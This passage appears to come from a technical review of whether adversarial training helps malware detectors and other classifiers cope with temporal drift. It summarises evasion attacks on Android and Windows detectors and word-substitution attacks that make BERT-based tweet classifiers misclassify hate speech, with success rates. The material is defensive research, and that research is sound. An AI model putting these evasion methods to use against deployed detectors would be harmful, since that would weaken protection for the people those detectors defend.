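If adversarial training slows decay, its advantage should grow as a detector ages, so a test on the next month's malware would show little of it. The advantage should be easiest to see in detectors that nobody updates. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden and colleagues left seven Android malware detectors unchanged for up to three years, with and without adversarial training, and compared them with detectors that received new labels every month.

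They used Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 that follows the advice of Chow and colleagues on dates and labels. All the apps come from the Google Play store, and each is dated by the day the store published it. About a tenth count as malware, which means that at least two antivirus products flag them.

The researchers trained each detector on a random half of one year's apps, from either 2021 or 2022, and tested it on apps from the following months. They repeated this with ten random seeds. The seven detectors were a linear support vector machine (SVM); SecSVM, a linear detector with capped weights; the DeepDrebin neural network; RAMDA; HCC; a random forest, in which 101 decision trees vote; and DRMD, which learns to classify apps through trial and reward. All seven used the same 10,000 Drebin features in this comparison.

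Adversarial training took 15 rounds. In each round, an attack program searched for altered versions of the training malware that the current detector classified as harmless. The researchers added these versions to the training data, labelled as malware, and retrained the detector. They ran the 15 rounds once with APG, an existing attack, and once with REPLICANT, their own stronger attack. A detector trained this way is often called hardened.

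To summarise the later months, they took the area under time (AUT) of the F-measure for each training year and averaged the two results:

A-AUT = ½ × (AUT after training on 2021 apps + AUT after training on 2022 apps).

Averaging over two training years is meant to make the result depend less on which year was chosen, but two years are few, and both sets of detectors were tested on apps from 2023 and 2024. The paper calls the result a three-year figure, but the data end in 2024, so only the detectors trained on 2021 apps could be tested on three years of later apps. The others had at most two.

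### A lower start and a slightly higher average

The table gives F-measures on a scale of 100, for unaltered apps only.

| Detector | First month, standard | First month, APG | First month, REPLICANT | A-AUT, standard | A-AUT, APG | A-AUT, REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 25.8 | 25.7 | 25.0 |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 68.3 | 60.8 | 24.7 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 84.0 | 81.8 | 23.5 | 25.0 | 31.8 |
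| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 24.7 | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 23.9 | 27.9 | 28.5 |
| HCC | 82.3 | 77.6 | 81.7 | 28.6 | 25.1 | 26.3 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 36.0 | 33.4 | 33.8 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 27.8 | 29.5 |

On average, hardening with the stronger attack lowered performance by 5.6 points in the first month but raised it by 2.8 points over the whole period. Hardening with the weaker attack lowered it by 3.1 points and raised it by 1.1. This order fits the paper's explanation that REPLICANT produces more varied copies of the malware, and that this variety helps the detector a little once real malware starts to change.

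With training against the stronger attack, the gap between the first month and the long-run average shrank from 54 points to 45, and it shrank for every detector except HCC. This is some evidence of slower decay, but a detector that starts lower also has less room to fall. Hardened DRMD fell by less than standard DRMD but was still worse both at the start and on average. DeepDrebin provides clearer evidence, because its hardened version started level with the standard one, or slightly above it, and averaged 4.3 points more.

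Hardening against either attack helped the same four detectors, which had the lowest averages under standard training, and hurt the three that had aged best. Hardening thus seems to have helped the detectors with the most room to improve, but the standard version of DRMD still beat every hardened detector in the table. An operator choosing a detector in 2021 to leave unchanged would have gained far more by picking DRMD than by hardening one of the others. Angioni and colleagues had found that bounding weights slowed decay in Drebin, but SecSVM, which bounds its weights, averaged slightly less than the uncapped SVM with standard training.

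McFadden and colleagues report that the mean gain from the stronger attack is statistically significant. However, their intervals come from the ten seeds, so they measure how much the result depends on the random data split and the randomness in training, but not on the choice of detectors. The changes across the seven detectors range from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 8.3, and their mean has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A different set of seven detectors could well have shown no mean gain.

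Even the improved average is very low. A tenth of the apps are malicious, so a program that flagged every app would have an F-measure of 18. The standard detectors trained on 2021 apps missed, on average, 64 per cent of the malware in 2022, 87 per cent in 2023 and 95 per cent in 2024. These averages also include detectors with two other sets of features. A detector that catches 5 per cent of malware can't have an F-measure above 10, even with no false alarms, so by 2024 most of these detectors scored worse than the program that flags everything.

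The size of this drop depends partly on what counts as malware. When the researchers required four antivirus products, instead of two, to flag an app, which leaves out the less obvious malware, the detectors missed 47 per cent of the malware from 2022 and 66 per cent from 2023.

### Better detection or just more alarms

Hardening adds many malicious examples to the training data and no harmless ones. A detector trained on this data may flag more apps, both malicious and harmless, and that alone can raise a very low F-measure.

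The F-measure equals twice the number of malicious apps caught, divided by the sum of the apps flagged and the malicious apps present. Flagging one more app adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the app is malware. Flagging an app therefore raises the F-measure, on average, when the app's chance of being malware is more than half the current F-measure. If a tenth of all apps are malicious, a detector with an F-measure below about 20 can improve its score by flagging more apps at random.

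Suppose a detector checks 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware, and then flags 15 of the remaining apps by drawing lots.

| Period | Malware caught | Harmless apps flagged | F-measure | F-measure with 15 random flags added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 75 | 9 | 81.5 | 75.8 |
| Third year | 5 | 9 | 8.8 | 10.0 |

Random flags produce the same pattern as hardening, a lower score at first and a higher one later, but the sizes don't match. Random flags that lower the score by 5.7 points in the first month raise it by only 1.2 in the third year. They would still lower it in any month when it is well above 20, so they couldn't raise the average by 2.8.

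But a detector that flags more apps adds those with the next highest suspicion scores, not a random sample. If five of the 15 extra apps in the third year were malware, the F-measure would rise to 15.5. A standard detector with a lower threshold might do just as well, in which case the gain would not come from preparing for an attacker.

The change in the training mix was probably large. If the collection is spread evenly over its four years, a training half holds about 28,000 apps, about 2,800 of them malware. In one trial with five seeds, the 15 rounds with the stronger attack produced about 52,000 altered copies. This figure could be the average for one detector, which would have raised malware's share of the training data from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent, or the total over all seven detectors and five seeds, which would have raised it to about 15 per cent.

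A change of this kind can matter even when there is no attacker. Kan and colleagues improved detectors by tuning the mix of malware and harmless apps in their training data, without simulating any attack.

The results differ by detector. SecSVM lost 17.9 points in the first month but gained 7.5 on average, which strongly suggests that it had become too quick to flag software as malware. The random forest gained even more and lost only 1.5 points in the first month, and DeepDrebin lost nothing. If these two detectors flagged more software, most of the additional flags must have been correct. They could have learned to recognise malware better, or their standard versions could have flagged too little from the start, as detectors trained on data with little malware often do.

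The paper has no control that would distinguish between these interpretations. McFadden and colleagues do not report the hardened detectors' precision or false-positive rate, and they did not train a detector on a matching number of unaltered copies of the malware. Either those figures or that comparison would have helped. The most direct check would be to set each detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate and compare how much malware the detectors catch in each later month.

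Li, Akil and Bertino did match false-positive rates in their study of Windows malware, by setting every detector's threshold on the same set of harmless files. None of their eight hardened versions beat the unhardened one on the next month's malware. The one-period tests by Bošanský and colleagues, which kept the class shares equal, also found little or no gain. Hardening therefore brought little or no benefit where researchers controlled the number of alarms, which supports the extra-alarms explanation. It doesn't prove it, because the detectors were at most a few months out of date, and neither study could have detected a benefit that takes a year to appear.

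### What monthly labels achieved

For another comparison, McFadden and colleagues updated the detectors every month using active learning, with 400 new labels each time. That is about 13 labels a day, which seems manageable for an antivirus company.

The next table compares five ways of running the detectors. The attack columns give the share of altered malware that got past them, averaged over the same months. In the first, the attacker had full access to the detector while preparing the attack. In the second, the attacker prepared on a substitute and saw only the real detector's verdicts.

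| Procedure | F-measure (A-AUT) | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Standard, updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, then updated monthly | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Updated and hardened every month | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning raised the average by 23.1 points, about eight times the 2.8 points gained from hardening. The paper doesn't mention any delay in getting the labels, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller, but only a very long delay would reduce it to 2.8 points.

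The paper calls adaptation to drift and robustness to attack "largely orthogonal" because of the results in the second and third rows. Monthly updates nearly doubled the F-measure but left the detectors almost as easy to fool as before, while hardening made them nearly immune to these attacks but did little to improve detection of later malware. The two procedures supply different information. The monthly labels cover new apps, including new kinds of malware, but almost never apps altered the way the attack alters them. The hardened detector was trained on thousands of altered apps, all derived from malware of the training year.

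The same paper observes that malware authors keep changing their programs partly to avoid detection, so some of the drift in this field is evasion. If real evasion resembled the simulated attacks, a detector that resists 99.9 per cent of them should have aged much better than it did. Either most of the drift in these apps has other causes, such as new malware families and changes in harmless apps, or real malware authors evade detectors in ways the attack program doesn't simulate. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but under either one, an operator can't rely on this kind of hardening to slow decay.

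Hardening and updating affect each other, even though they are described as orthogonal. When the researchers first hardened the detectors and then updated them every month on ordinary apps, attack success rose from 0.1 to 19.4 per cent. Each update fitted the detectors more closely to the new apps, and nothing in the new data preserved the earlier protection. The F-measure of these detectors was also 1.9 points lower than that of detectors that had only been updated, whereas hardening had helped slightly when the detectors were not updated.

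The combined procedure in the last row avoids most of this loss. Every month, the researchers ran one round of hardening on the newly collected malware and added the altered copies to the update. The procedure's F-measure of 49.0 was not significantly different from the 49.8 of plain active learning, and the attack success rate stayed below 1 per cent.

These attack figures overstate how well the defence works, because the attack programs were fixed at the end of the training period and never adjusted to the detectors they later faced. When McFadden and colleagues gave attackers full access to the hardened detectors, 9.9 per cent of REPLICANT attacks and 16.3 per cent of APG attacks succeeded. They also found that robustness fell quickly as attackers gained capabilities not used in training, with REPLICANT's success rate rising from 8.7 to 91.3 per cent. They didn't test an attacker who adapts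 every month to the combined procedure.

### Hardening a detector that already adapts

Li, Akil and Bertino hardened a detector whose designers had trained it on malware from March to May 2024, as well as on files from the latest month, to cope with drift. The designers had tested it only on unaltered files.

Attacks succeeded every time when the attacker knew the detector's internal workings and changed the feature values directly. A more realistic attack, which alters working files with access only to the detector's scores, succeeded 13 per cent of the time.

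Hardening helped only against the kind of attack used in training. Training on small changes to the features of both old and new malware cut the success rate of equally small changes from 100 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent, but changes four times as large still succeeded in 76 to 87 per cent of cases. Training on the larger changes reduced that to between 12 and 16 per cent, but lowered the detection rate for ordinary malware by more than 10 percentage points. None of these versions was reliably better than the original against altered working files, and the versions hardened with working files failed every time against changes to features.

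To compare the versions fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions recognised in its original form. This left as few as 54 files in one month at the strictest threshold, so differences of a few points between versions mean little. The gaps between 3 and 76 per cent, and between 5 and 100 per cent, are far too large to be due to chance.

The age of the malware used for hardening also mattered. Hardening with altered working files from the latest month alone cut that attack's success to 5.1 per cent and left ordinary detection almost unchanged. When the researchers also replaced the older malware with altered files, attack success fell only slightly further, to 3.2 per cent, but ordinary detection fell by more than half. Each monthly update then took 18.4 hours, most of it spent preparing the older files, compared with about 15 minutes without hardening.

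On both Android and Windows, the researchers could harden a regularly updated detector on its newest malware with almost no loss in ordinary detection. But the hardened detector did no better on later malware than the same detector without hardening.

### Whether age makes a detector easier to fool

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (May 2026) examines whether malware detectors that have not been hardened against attacks become more vulnerable to them as they age.

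The study uses KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. One part of the data comes from about 78,000 apps run on real phones, and the other from about 64,000 apps run on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The researchers trained seven kinds of model on apps from a single year and tested each model on apps from that year and every later year. Some models used 166 static features, such as the permissions an app requests. Others used 288 dynamic features, which count the calls an app makes to the operating system while it runs.

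To test vulnerability, they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with a simple linear model to alter the apps' features, then tested the seven models on the altered apps. In the table, loss under attack is the difference between a model's accuracy on altered apps from its training year and on those from later years. Attack success is the share of correct classifications that became wrong after the alteration.

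| Data | Features | Accuracy on unaltered later apps | Loss under attack | Attack success | Correlation of loss with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Static | 80.7% | 10.5 points | 22.2% | 0.76 |
| Emulator | Dynamic | 74.3% | 18.0 points | 0.3% | 0.68 |
| Real phones | Static | 86.1% | 9.6 points | 18.2% | 0.69 |
| Real phones | Dynamic | 78.2% | 16.9 points | 0.2% | 0.56 |

The loss under attack grew with the number of years between training and test data in all four cases. The paper concludes that age is associated with lower robustness, but it does not claim that age causes it.

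The association is weaker evidence than it appears, because accuracy on altered apps also falls when a model gets worse at classifying unaltered ones. With dynamic features, accuracy on altered apps fell by 17 to 18 points, but the attack overturned at most 0.3 per cent of correct classifications, so nearly all of the fall must be ordinary decay. With static features, the attack was effective, but no more so in later years than in the training year. The median ratio of attack success in a later year to attack success in the training year was 1.02 for the emulator data and 1.00 for the real phones. However, the paper describes some cases, mostly models trained on the oldest apps, in which accuracy fell faster on altered apps than on unaltered ones.

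The correlations also rest on little data. Their p-values, from 0.003 to 0.046, correspond to 13 data points, presumably one for each gap from 0 to 12 years. Only models trained on the earliest years can have the longest gaps, so the effect of age is mixed with anything peculiar to those years.

Retraining on all past years gave mixed results. With static features, it cut the loss under attack to 3.6 points on the emulator data and 1.4 on real phones, although attack success rose slightly in both. With dynamic features, the retrained models were less accurate than the single-year models even on unaltered apps (60.5 per cent compared with 74.3 per cent on the emulator data). The altered apps in this study were only lists of feature values, and many may not correspond to any app that would run.

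*REPLICANT* contains better evidence on the same question, though it presents this evidence as a check on its attack. The researchers attacked standard detectors with malware from the training year and each of the next three years. They used only malware that every detector recognised unaltered, so ordinary decay does not affect the comparison.

| Age of the detector | REPLICANT's success | Success of random changes |
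|---|---|---|
| Same year | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| One year | 78.7% | 58.9% |
| Two years | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| Three years | 95.4% | 87.6% |

Both kinds of attack worked more often on older detectors, and the rise was steeper for random changes. Against a three-year-old detector, an attacker had little need to choose changes carefully. A likely reason, which *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* also proposes, is that new malware resembles the old less and less, so the detector recognises what it still catches by a narrower margin and a smaller change can hide it. The last row covers only detectors trained on 2021 apps, and the malware that all seven detectors still recognise after three years is a small and perhaps unusual group. Still, the rise is large and appears at every step.

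Hardened detectors did not show the same weakness, and the fixed attacks almost never succeeded against them over the whole test period. But attack success counts only malware that the detectors recognise in its unaltered form, so a detector can score as almost perfectly robust for years while missing most new malware.

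## Drift without an attacker: text, images and tables

Some of the change in spam and malware comes from people trying to get past a filter, so training against a simulated attacker might prepare a classifier for it. Fashions in school portraits and topics in the news change for other reasons. Adversarial training could still slow decay on such data if the natural changes happened to fall within its perturbation set, or if it made the model rely less on features that would later become less predictive.

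### A hate-speech study without dates

In *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, Omar and Mohaisen (2022) studied whether the benefits of adversarial training last once a language model is in use. They used three collections of tweets from TweetEval, a public benchmark. One is labeled for irony (2,862 training tweets), one for hate speech (9,000) and one for offensive language (11,916). The three models were a version of BERT, a version of RoBERTa (a similar language model) and CNERG, a hate-speech detector.

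Omar and Mohaisen's attack program ranks the words of a tweet by their influence on the model's output, then replaces the most influential ones with words of similar meaning until the model misclassifies the tweet. They attacked each model with 200 altered tweets, retrained the models with altered tweets from the irony collection, and attacked them again on all three collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

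| Collection | Model | Unaltered tweets | Under attack | Under attack, after adversarial training on irony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | BERT | 92.6 | 12.7 | 78.4 |
| Irony | RoBERTa | 87.4 | 14.9 | 70.1 |
| Irony | CNERG | 79.2 | 11.0 | 63.0 |
| Hate | BERT | 89.1 | 13.4 | 21.7 |
| Hate | RoBERTa | 87.0 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Hate | CNERG | 74.3 | 11.9 | 17.5 |
| Offensive | BERT | 90.6 | 8.0 | 16.7 |
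| Offensive | RoBERTa | 88.0 | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| Offensive | CNERG | 82.0 | 4.6 | 11.8 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 52 to 66 points on the irony collection, but by only 6 to 9 points on the other two. BERT scored about as badly in a similar sentiment-analysis experiment, at 15.8 per cent on film reviews and 19.9 per cent on Yelp reviews. Omar and Mohaisen conclude that the benefit depends on the task and the dataset. They describe the benefit as temporary and attribute the low scores to the kind of distribution shift that degrades models over time.

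The experiment doesn't support the claim about time. The three collections come from different sources and are labelled for different things, and the paper gives no dates for any of them. A model that recognises irony would probably detect hate speech poorly even in tweets from the same week. The paper also reports the adversarially trained models' accuracy only under attack, so it contains no evidence on how well they classify ordinary later tweets.

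There is better support for the study's other concern, that updating a hardened model on ordinary new data wears away its protection. The hardened Android detectors also lost protection when they were updated this way.

### Image models under natural change

The largest comparison for images is several years old. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models on artificially altered photos and on seven natural shifts, which use only unmodified images. The models were trained to classify photos from ImageNet, a large public collection, and 86 of them had some form of robust training, including adversarial training.

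A more accurate model usually does better on new photos too, even if its training did nothing special to prepare it for them. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve to 78 standard models that predicts accuracy on the new photos from accuracy on the ordinary test set. They then defined two measures:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photos − accuracy that the curve predicts

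relative robustness = accuracy on the new photos with robust training − accuracy on them without it.

Suppose a standard model scores 76 per cent on ordinary photos and 64 per cent on new ones. After robust training, it scores 66 and 60 per cent. The curve predicts that a standard model with 66 per cent on ordinary photos would get 53 per cent on the new ones. The effective robustness is 7 points (60 − 53) and the relative robustness is −4 points (60 − 64). The robust model loses less accuracy than expected on the new photos, but the standard model is still more accurate on both sets.

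Adversarially trained models showed this pattern on video. In two tests that compare neighbouring frames of the same clip, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points. But among models built on ResNet50, a widely used image network, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. These tests also resemble an attack more than drift, because neighbouring frames differ only slightly and each model is scored on whichever nearby frame it handles worst.

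Four other tests used photos that researchers had collected separately from ImageNet. On three of them, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on the new photos almost perfectly, and robust training made little difference. On the fourth, the prediction fitted less well, and a few adversarially trained models beat it. Taori and colleagues found that only larger and more varied training data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably: one network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted. These tests show how well robust training works under unplanned changes in general rather than under ageing, because none of them splits the data by time.

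No recent study seems to have repeated the comparison with newer adversarially trained models, but *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested pretraining. Pretraining raised a ResNet50's score from 60 to 83 per cent on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 53 to 68 per cent on real-world datasets. Foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, also did well on the controlled shifts but were often less effective on real-world data.

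*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the worst-case search but changes the perturbation set. A generative network first learns how a natural condition, such as bad weather, changes an image. Training then searches for the most harmful version of that condition instead of the most harmful small change to the pixels. The paper reports accuracy up to 20 to 30 points higher than that of existing adversarially robust classifiers under difficult natural conditions. That is the best case, and the comparison favours this method because training against small pixel changes often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The result still suggests that robust training can help with natural change when the designer has examples of the change. Someone training a model in 1969 could have collected examples of snow, but had no way to collect examples of later changes such as 1980s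 hairstyles.

### Preparing for the worst past period

A designer with only timestamped examples from the past can still use differences between past periods as a guide to how much the future might differ. Yao and colleagues included several such methods in *Wild-Time*. None of them alters the inputs to raise the loss, so the benchmark doesn't test adversarial training in the usual sense. The closest is GroupDRO-T, a form of distributionally robust optimisation that treats each run of consecutive periods as a group and minimises the loss on the worst group.

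Two other methods aim to learn features that stay consistent over time. IRM-T learns features for which the same classifier is best in every group, and CORAL-T makes the statistics of the features similar across groups. Sequential fine-tuning, the last method in the table, is simpler and trains on one period after another, so the newest data have the most influence. The table gives average scores on later periods, measured by AUC for deaths in hospital and accuracy for the other tasks.

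| Task | Standard | Worst group (GroupDRO-T) | Invariant classifier (IRM-T) | Similar features (CORAL-T) | Sequential fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | 79.5 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| Satellite images | 54.1 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 44.3 |
| Return to hospital | 61.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 62.2 |
| Death in hospital | 72.9 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 63.4 |
| News headlines | 70.4 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 69.6 |
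| Preprint titles | 45.9 | 39.1 | 35.8 | 42.3 | 50.3 |

Worst-group training beat standard training on only one of the six tasks, predicting deaths in hospital. It led by 4 points there, well within the variation between the standard model's training runs, so the lead could easily be chance. It trailed by 10 points on satellite images and 7 on preprint titles.

These failures are easy to understand for a method that can only reweight past data, because the hardest past period may be hard for reasons unrelated to the future. IRM-T looks for stable features instead, so it may discard a word whose link to a preprint's category is slowly changing, even if that word would still help classify next year's preprints.

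Yao and colleagues chose each method's settings on random samples from the training periods instead of on the newest period, so their comparison isn't ideal for finding settings that keep working over time. They also tried updating the models period by period and testing them on the next few periods, and most of their conclusions stayed the same.

### Giving the model the date

A designer can let the model change with the date instead of looking for one that stays the same. *Training for the Future* (Nasery, Thakur and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called gradient interpolation. The neural network receives each example's date along with its features, and some of the network's internal thresholds also depend on the date.

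The date alone is not enough. A flexible network can learn a separate rule for every training period, with nothing to connect the rules to each other or to the next period. Nasery and colleagues therefore add a second term to the ordinary loss. For an example with features x, label y and date t, the training procedure minimises

loss(y, F(x, t)) + λ × [the maximum, over δ between −Δ and Δ, of loss(y, F(x, t − δ) + δ × F′(x, t − δ))].

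Here F gives the network's scores, F′ is the rate at which those scores change with the date, Δ limits the shift in time, and λ sets the weight of the second term. For a photo from 1960 and a δ of four years, the procedure calculates the scores the network would give the same photo if it were dated 1956, then adds four years of change at the 1956 rate. The loss is high if this straight-line forecast for 1960 misclassifies the photo. With a δ of minus four years, the calculation starts from 1964 and works backwards. For examples from the end of the training data, the starting date can fall after the training period, so the loss also shapes the network's behaviour at dates for which it has no examples.

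Training begins with the ordinary loss on all periods, from oldest to newest. The second stage uses only the most recent periods, usually two. For each small batch, the procedure starts with a random δ, changes it in the direction that raises the loss, and moves it back if it leaves the allowed range. It then adjusts the network's weights to lower the combined loss.

The search for the worst δ comes from adversarial training, but here it changes only the date, not the features. Nasery and colleagues also tested a more direct version, which gives the example a wrong date and requires the same label. That version pushes the network to ignore small differences in date, whereas gradient interpolation lets the scores change, provided they do so at a roughly steady rate.

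They illustrate the idea with artificial data, training on three periods and testing on a fourth. One feature agrees with the label 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the time in the three training periods, and a second agrees 60 per cent of the time in every period. Each of the others agrees 99 per cent of the time in a single period and is useless in the rest. With ordinary training, the classifier relied on these short-lived features and was right 49.5 per cent of the time in the fourth period, about the same as guessing. With gradient interpolation, it reached 70.9 per cent. A classifier that used only the first feature would have reached 90 per cent, because that feature's trend continues in the fourth period.

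The next table gives the error rate, in percent, in the period after training for four of the paper's datasets. The first two are artificial, with shapes or handwritten digits that rotate a little further in each period. Of the other two, one contains records of electricity demand and the other contains sensor readings from a space shuttle.

| Data | Standard | Sequential fine-tuning | Date as input, ordinary loss | Date as input, adversarial dates | Gradient interpolation |
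|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating shapes | 22.4 | 16.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Rotating digits | 18.6 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| Electricity demand | 23.0 | 27.3 | 18.5 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| Shuttle sensors | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Gradient interpolation made fewer errors than standard training on all four datasets. On the first three, at least 70 per cent of the improvement came from giving the network the date, without changing the loss. The worst-case search seems to have added very little. When Nasery and colleagues picked δ at random instead, the error rose from 3.5 to 3.8 per cent on the rotating shapes and from 7.7 to 8.0 per cent on the digits. Both increases are smaller than the variation between training runs.

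Gradient interpolation did not always have the lowest error. CIDA, which learns features that do not reveal the date, did better on electricity demand, with an error of 14.1 per cent. On a dataset about the popularity of online news, standard training had an error of 33.8 per cent, against 34.9 for gradient interpolation. Nasery and colleagues consider the news dataset the only one of theirs without strong drift. They tested on just one future period, which suits their aim of improving models that engineers retrain regularly but does not show how long the advantage lasts.

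### Forecasting features and weights

Later methods try to predict part of the future model. *Evolving Standardization for Continual Domain Generalization over Temporal Drift* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, EvoS. It records the mean and standard deviation of each of a network's internal features in every past period and trains an attention module to forecast the next values. It then subtracts the forecast mean from each feature and divides the result by the forecast standard deviation. If the forecasts are right, the classifier receives features on the same scale in every period.

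EvoS also trains a second network to distinguish current features from past ones, and trains the first network to make this difficult. Its designers call this component adversarial, although it doesn't simulate an attacker.

Xie and colleagues used several of the *Wild-Time* datasets but split them at different times from the original benchmark. For the yearbook photos, they trained on 1930 to 1993 and tested on the next 20 years. This split partly explains why standard training scored higher than in the original benchmark. The table gives average accuracy over the test periods.

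| Task | Standard | Sequential fine-tuning | EvoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | 88.5 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| Satellite images | 59.8 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| News headlines | 71.5 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| Preprint titles | 52.4 | 52.4 | 53.2 |

On the yearbook photos, EvoS beat standard training by 7 points, but sequential fine-tuning, which does no forecasting, beat it by 6. On each of the four tasks, EvoS was only 0.4 to 0.8 points better than sequential fine-tuning. On satellite images, both were more than 5 points worse than standard training. The comparison puts EvoS at a disadvantage, because EvoS is meant for when a model can't go back to earlier data, while the standard model trained on all the periods together.

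In the same tests, gradient interpolation scored highest on the yearbook photos, at 96.4 per cent. It scored 3 to 9 points below standard training on the other three tasks, but those results don't test the method's main idea. Xie and colleagues had to leave out the interpolation stage for those tasks because it needed too much memory for the larger networks.

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, say that earlier methods that adjust only the last layer of a large network struggle to beat standard training. Their method, TEA, trains one model on all the data, then makes a slightly adjusted copy for each period. It tracks how the copies' weights changed over time, forecasts the weights for the next period, and averages the copies, giving more influence to those closest to the forecast.

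TEA beat standard training by 7.5 points on the yearbook photos, 3.8 on CLEAR-100 (a set of dated photos in 100 classes), 2.7 on satellite images and 0.6 on news headlines. Part of this gain comes from averaging alone. DiWA, which averages several models without using their dates, gained 6.9 points on the yearbook photos, 1.5 on CLEAR-100, 1.0 on satellite images and almost nothing on headlines. TEA's forecasting and its copies for each period together added another 0.6 to 2.3 points.

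Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, adapt the idea to pretrained models with up to 8 billion weights. Their method, LoTiC, leaves the pretrained weights alone and adds a small correction to them:

correction at time t = B × F(t) × A.

B and A stay fixed, and only F(t), a much smaller matrix, varies over time. The method learns how F(t) changes across the training periods and extrapolates that change to future dates. With the larger of two image models, LoTiC had a 6.1 per cent error rate on later yearbook photos, compared with 12.5 per cent for standard training and 10.9 per cent for sequential fine-tuning.

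The results on text depended on the language model. With Qwen3 (0.6 billion weights), LoTiC reduced the error from 30.7 to 27.9 per cent on headlines and from 53.2 to 48.4 per cent on preprint titles. With LLaMA-3 (8 billion weights), it reduced the error by only 0.3 and 0.9 points, and sequential fine-tuning did better than LoTiC on preprints. Qwen3 came out in 2025 and LLaMA-3 in 2024, years after the last test headlines. Their pretraining text therefore very probably covers the test years, so neither result shows how well the method would have worked at the time.

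*FreKoo++* (2026) aims for a more general method that can produce a model's weights for any future date, even if the training periods are unevenly spaced.

### Where the methods helped

The largest gains came on data that continued a past trend. Cai and colleagues trained models on 15 positions of a rotating shape, each 18 degrees on from the last, and tested them on the next five. With the smallest language model, standard training had an error of 18.5 per cent and LoTiC 0.6 per cent. The test suits LoTiC particularly well because its formula for F(t) can describe a steady rotation exactly. An older method, Koodos, was also accurate at the first new position, but its decision boundary then stopped turning, so a test on the next period alone would not have shown the difference between the two methods.

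Real data are rarely so regular. Hairstyles and photographic quality in yearbook photos change over decades, and a model can partly learn the direction of that change. The news of 2016 to 2018 depended on events that no model could have predicted from 2012 to 2015 headlines. In these studies, no method beat standard training by more than 3 points on headlines, but several beat it by 6 or more on yearbook photos.

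Sequential fine-tuning worked well on those photos, which suggests that much of the gain came from reducing the influence of old data. The same approach lost 6 to 10 points on satellite images, probably because land use changes slowly and a model needs as many examples as possible to distinguish 62 types. This is the same trade-off between sampling error and drift error, and a designer can use held-back data from the newest period to compare the two ways of training.

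Adversarial training on altered features has weaker support. It helped most with small differences between video frames, which resemble the alterations used in training, but it lowered accuracy even there. None of these studies compares it with a well-tuned standard model on attacker-free data split by time, so its effect on natural decay remains largely untested.
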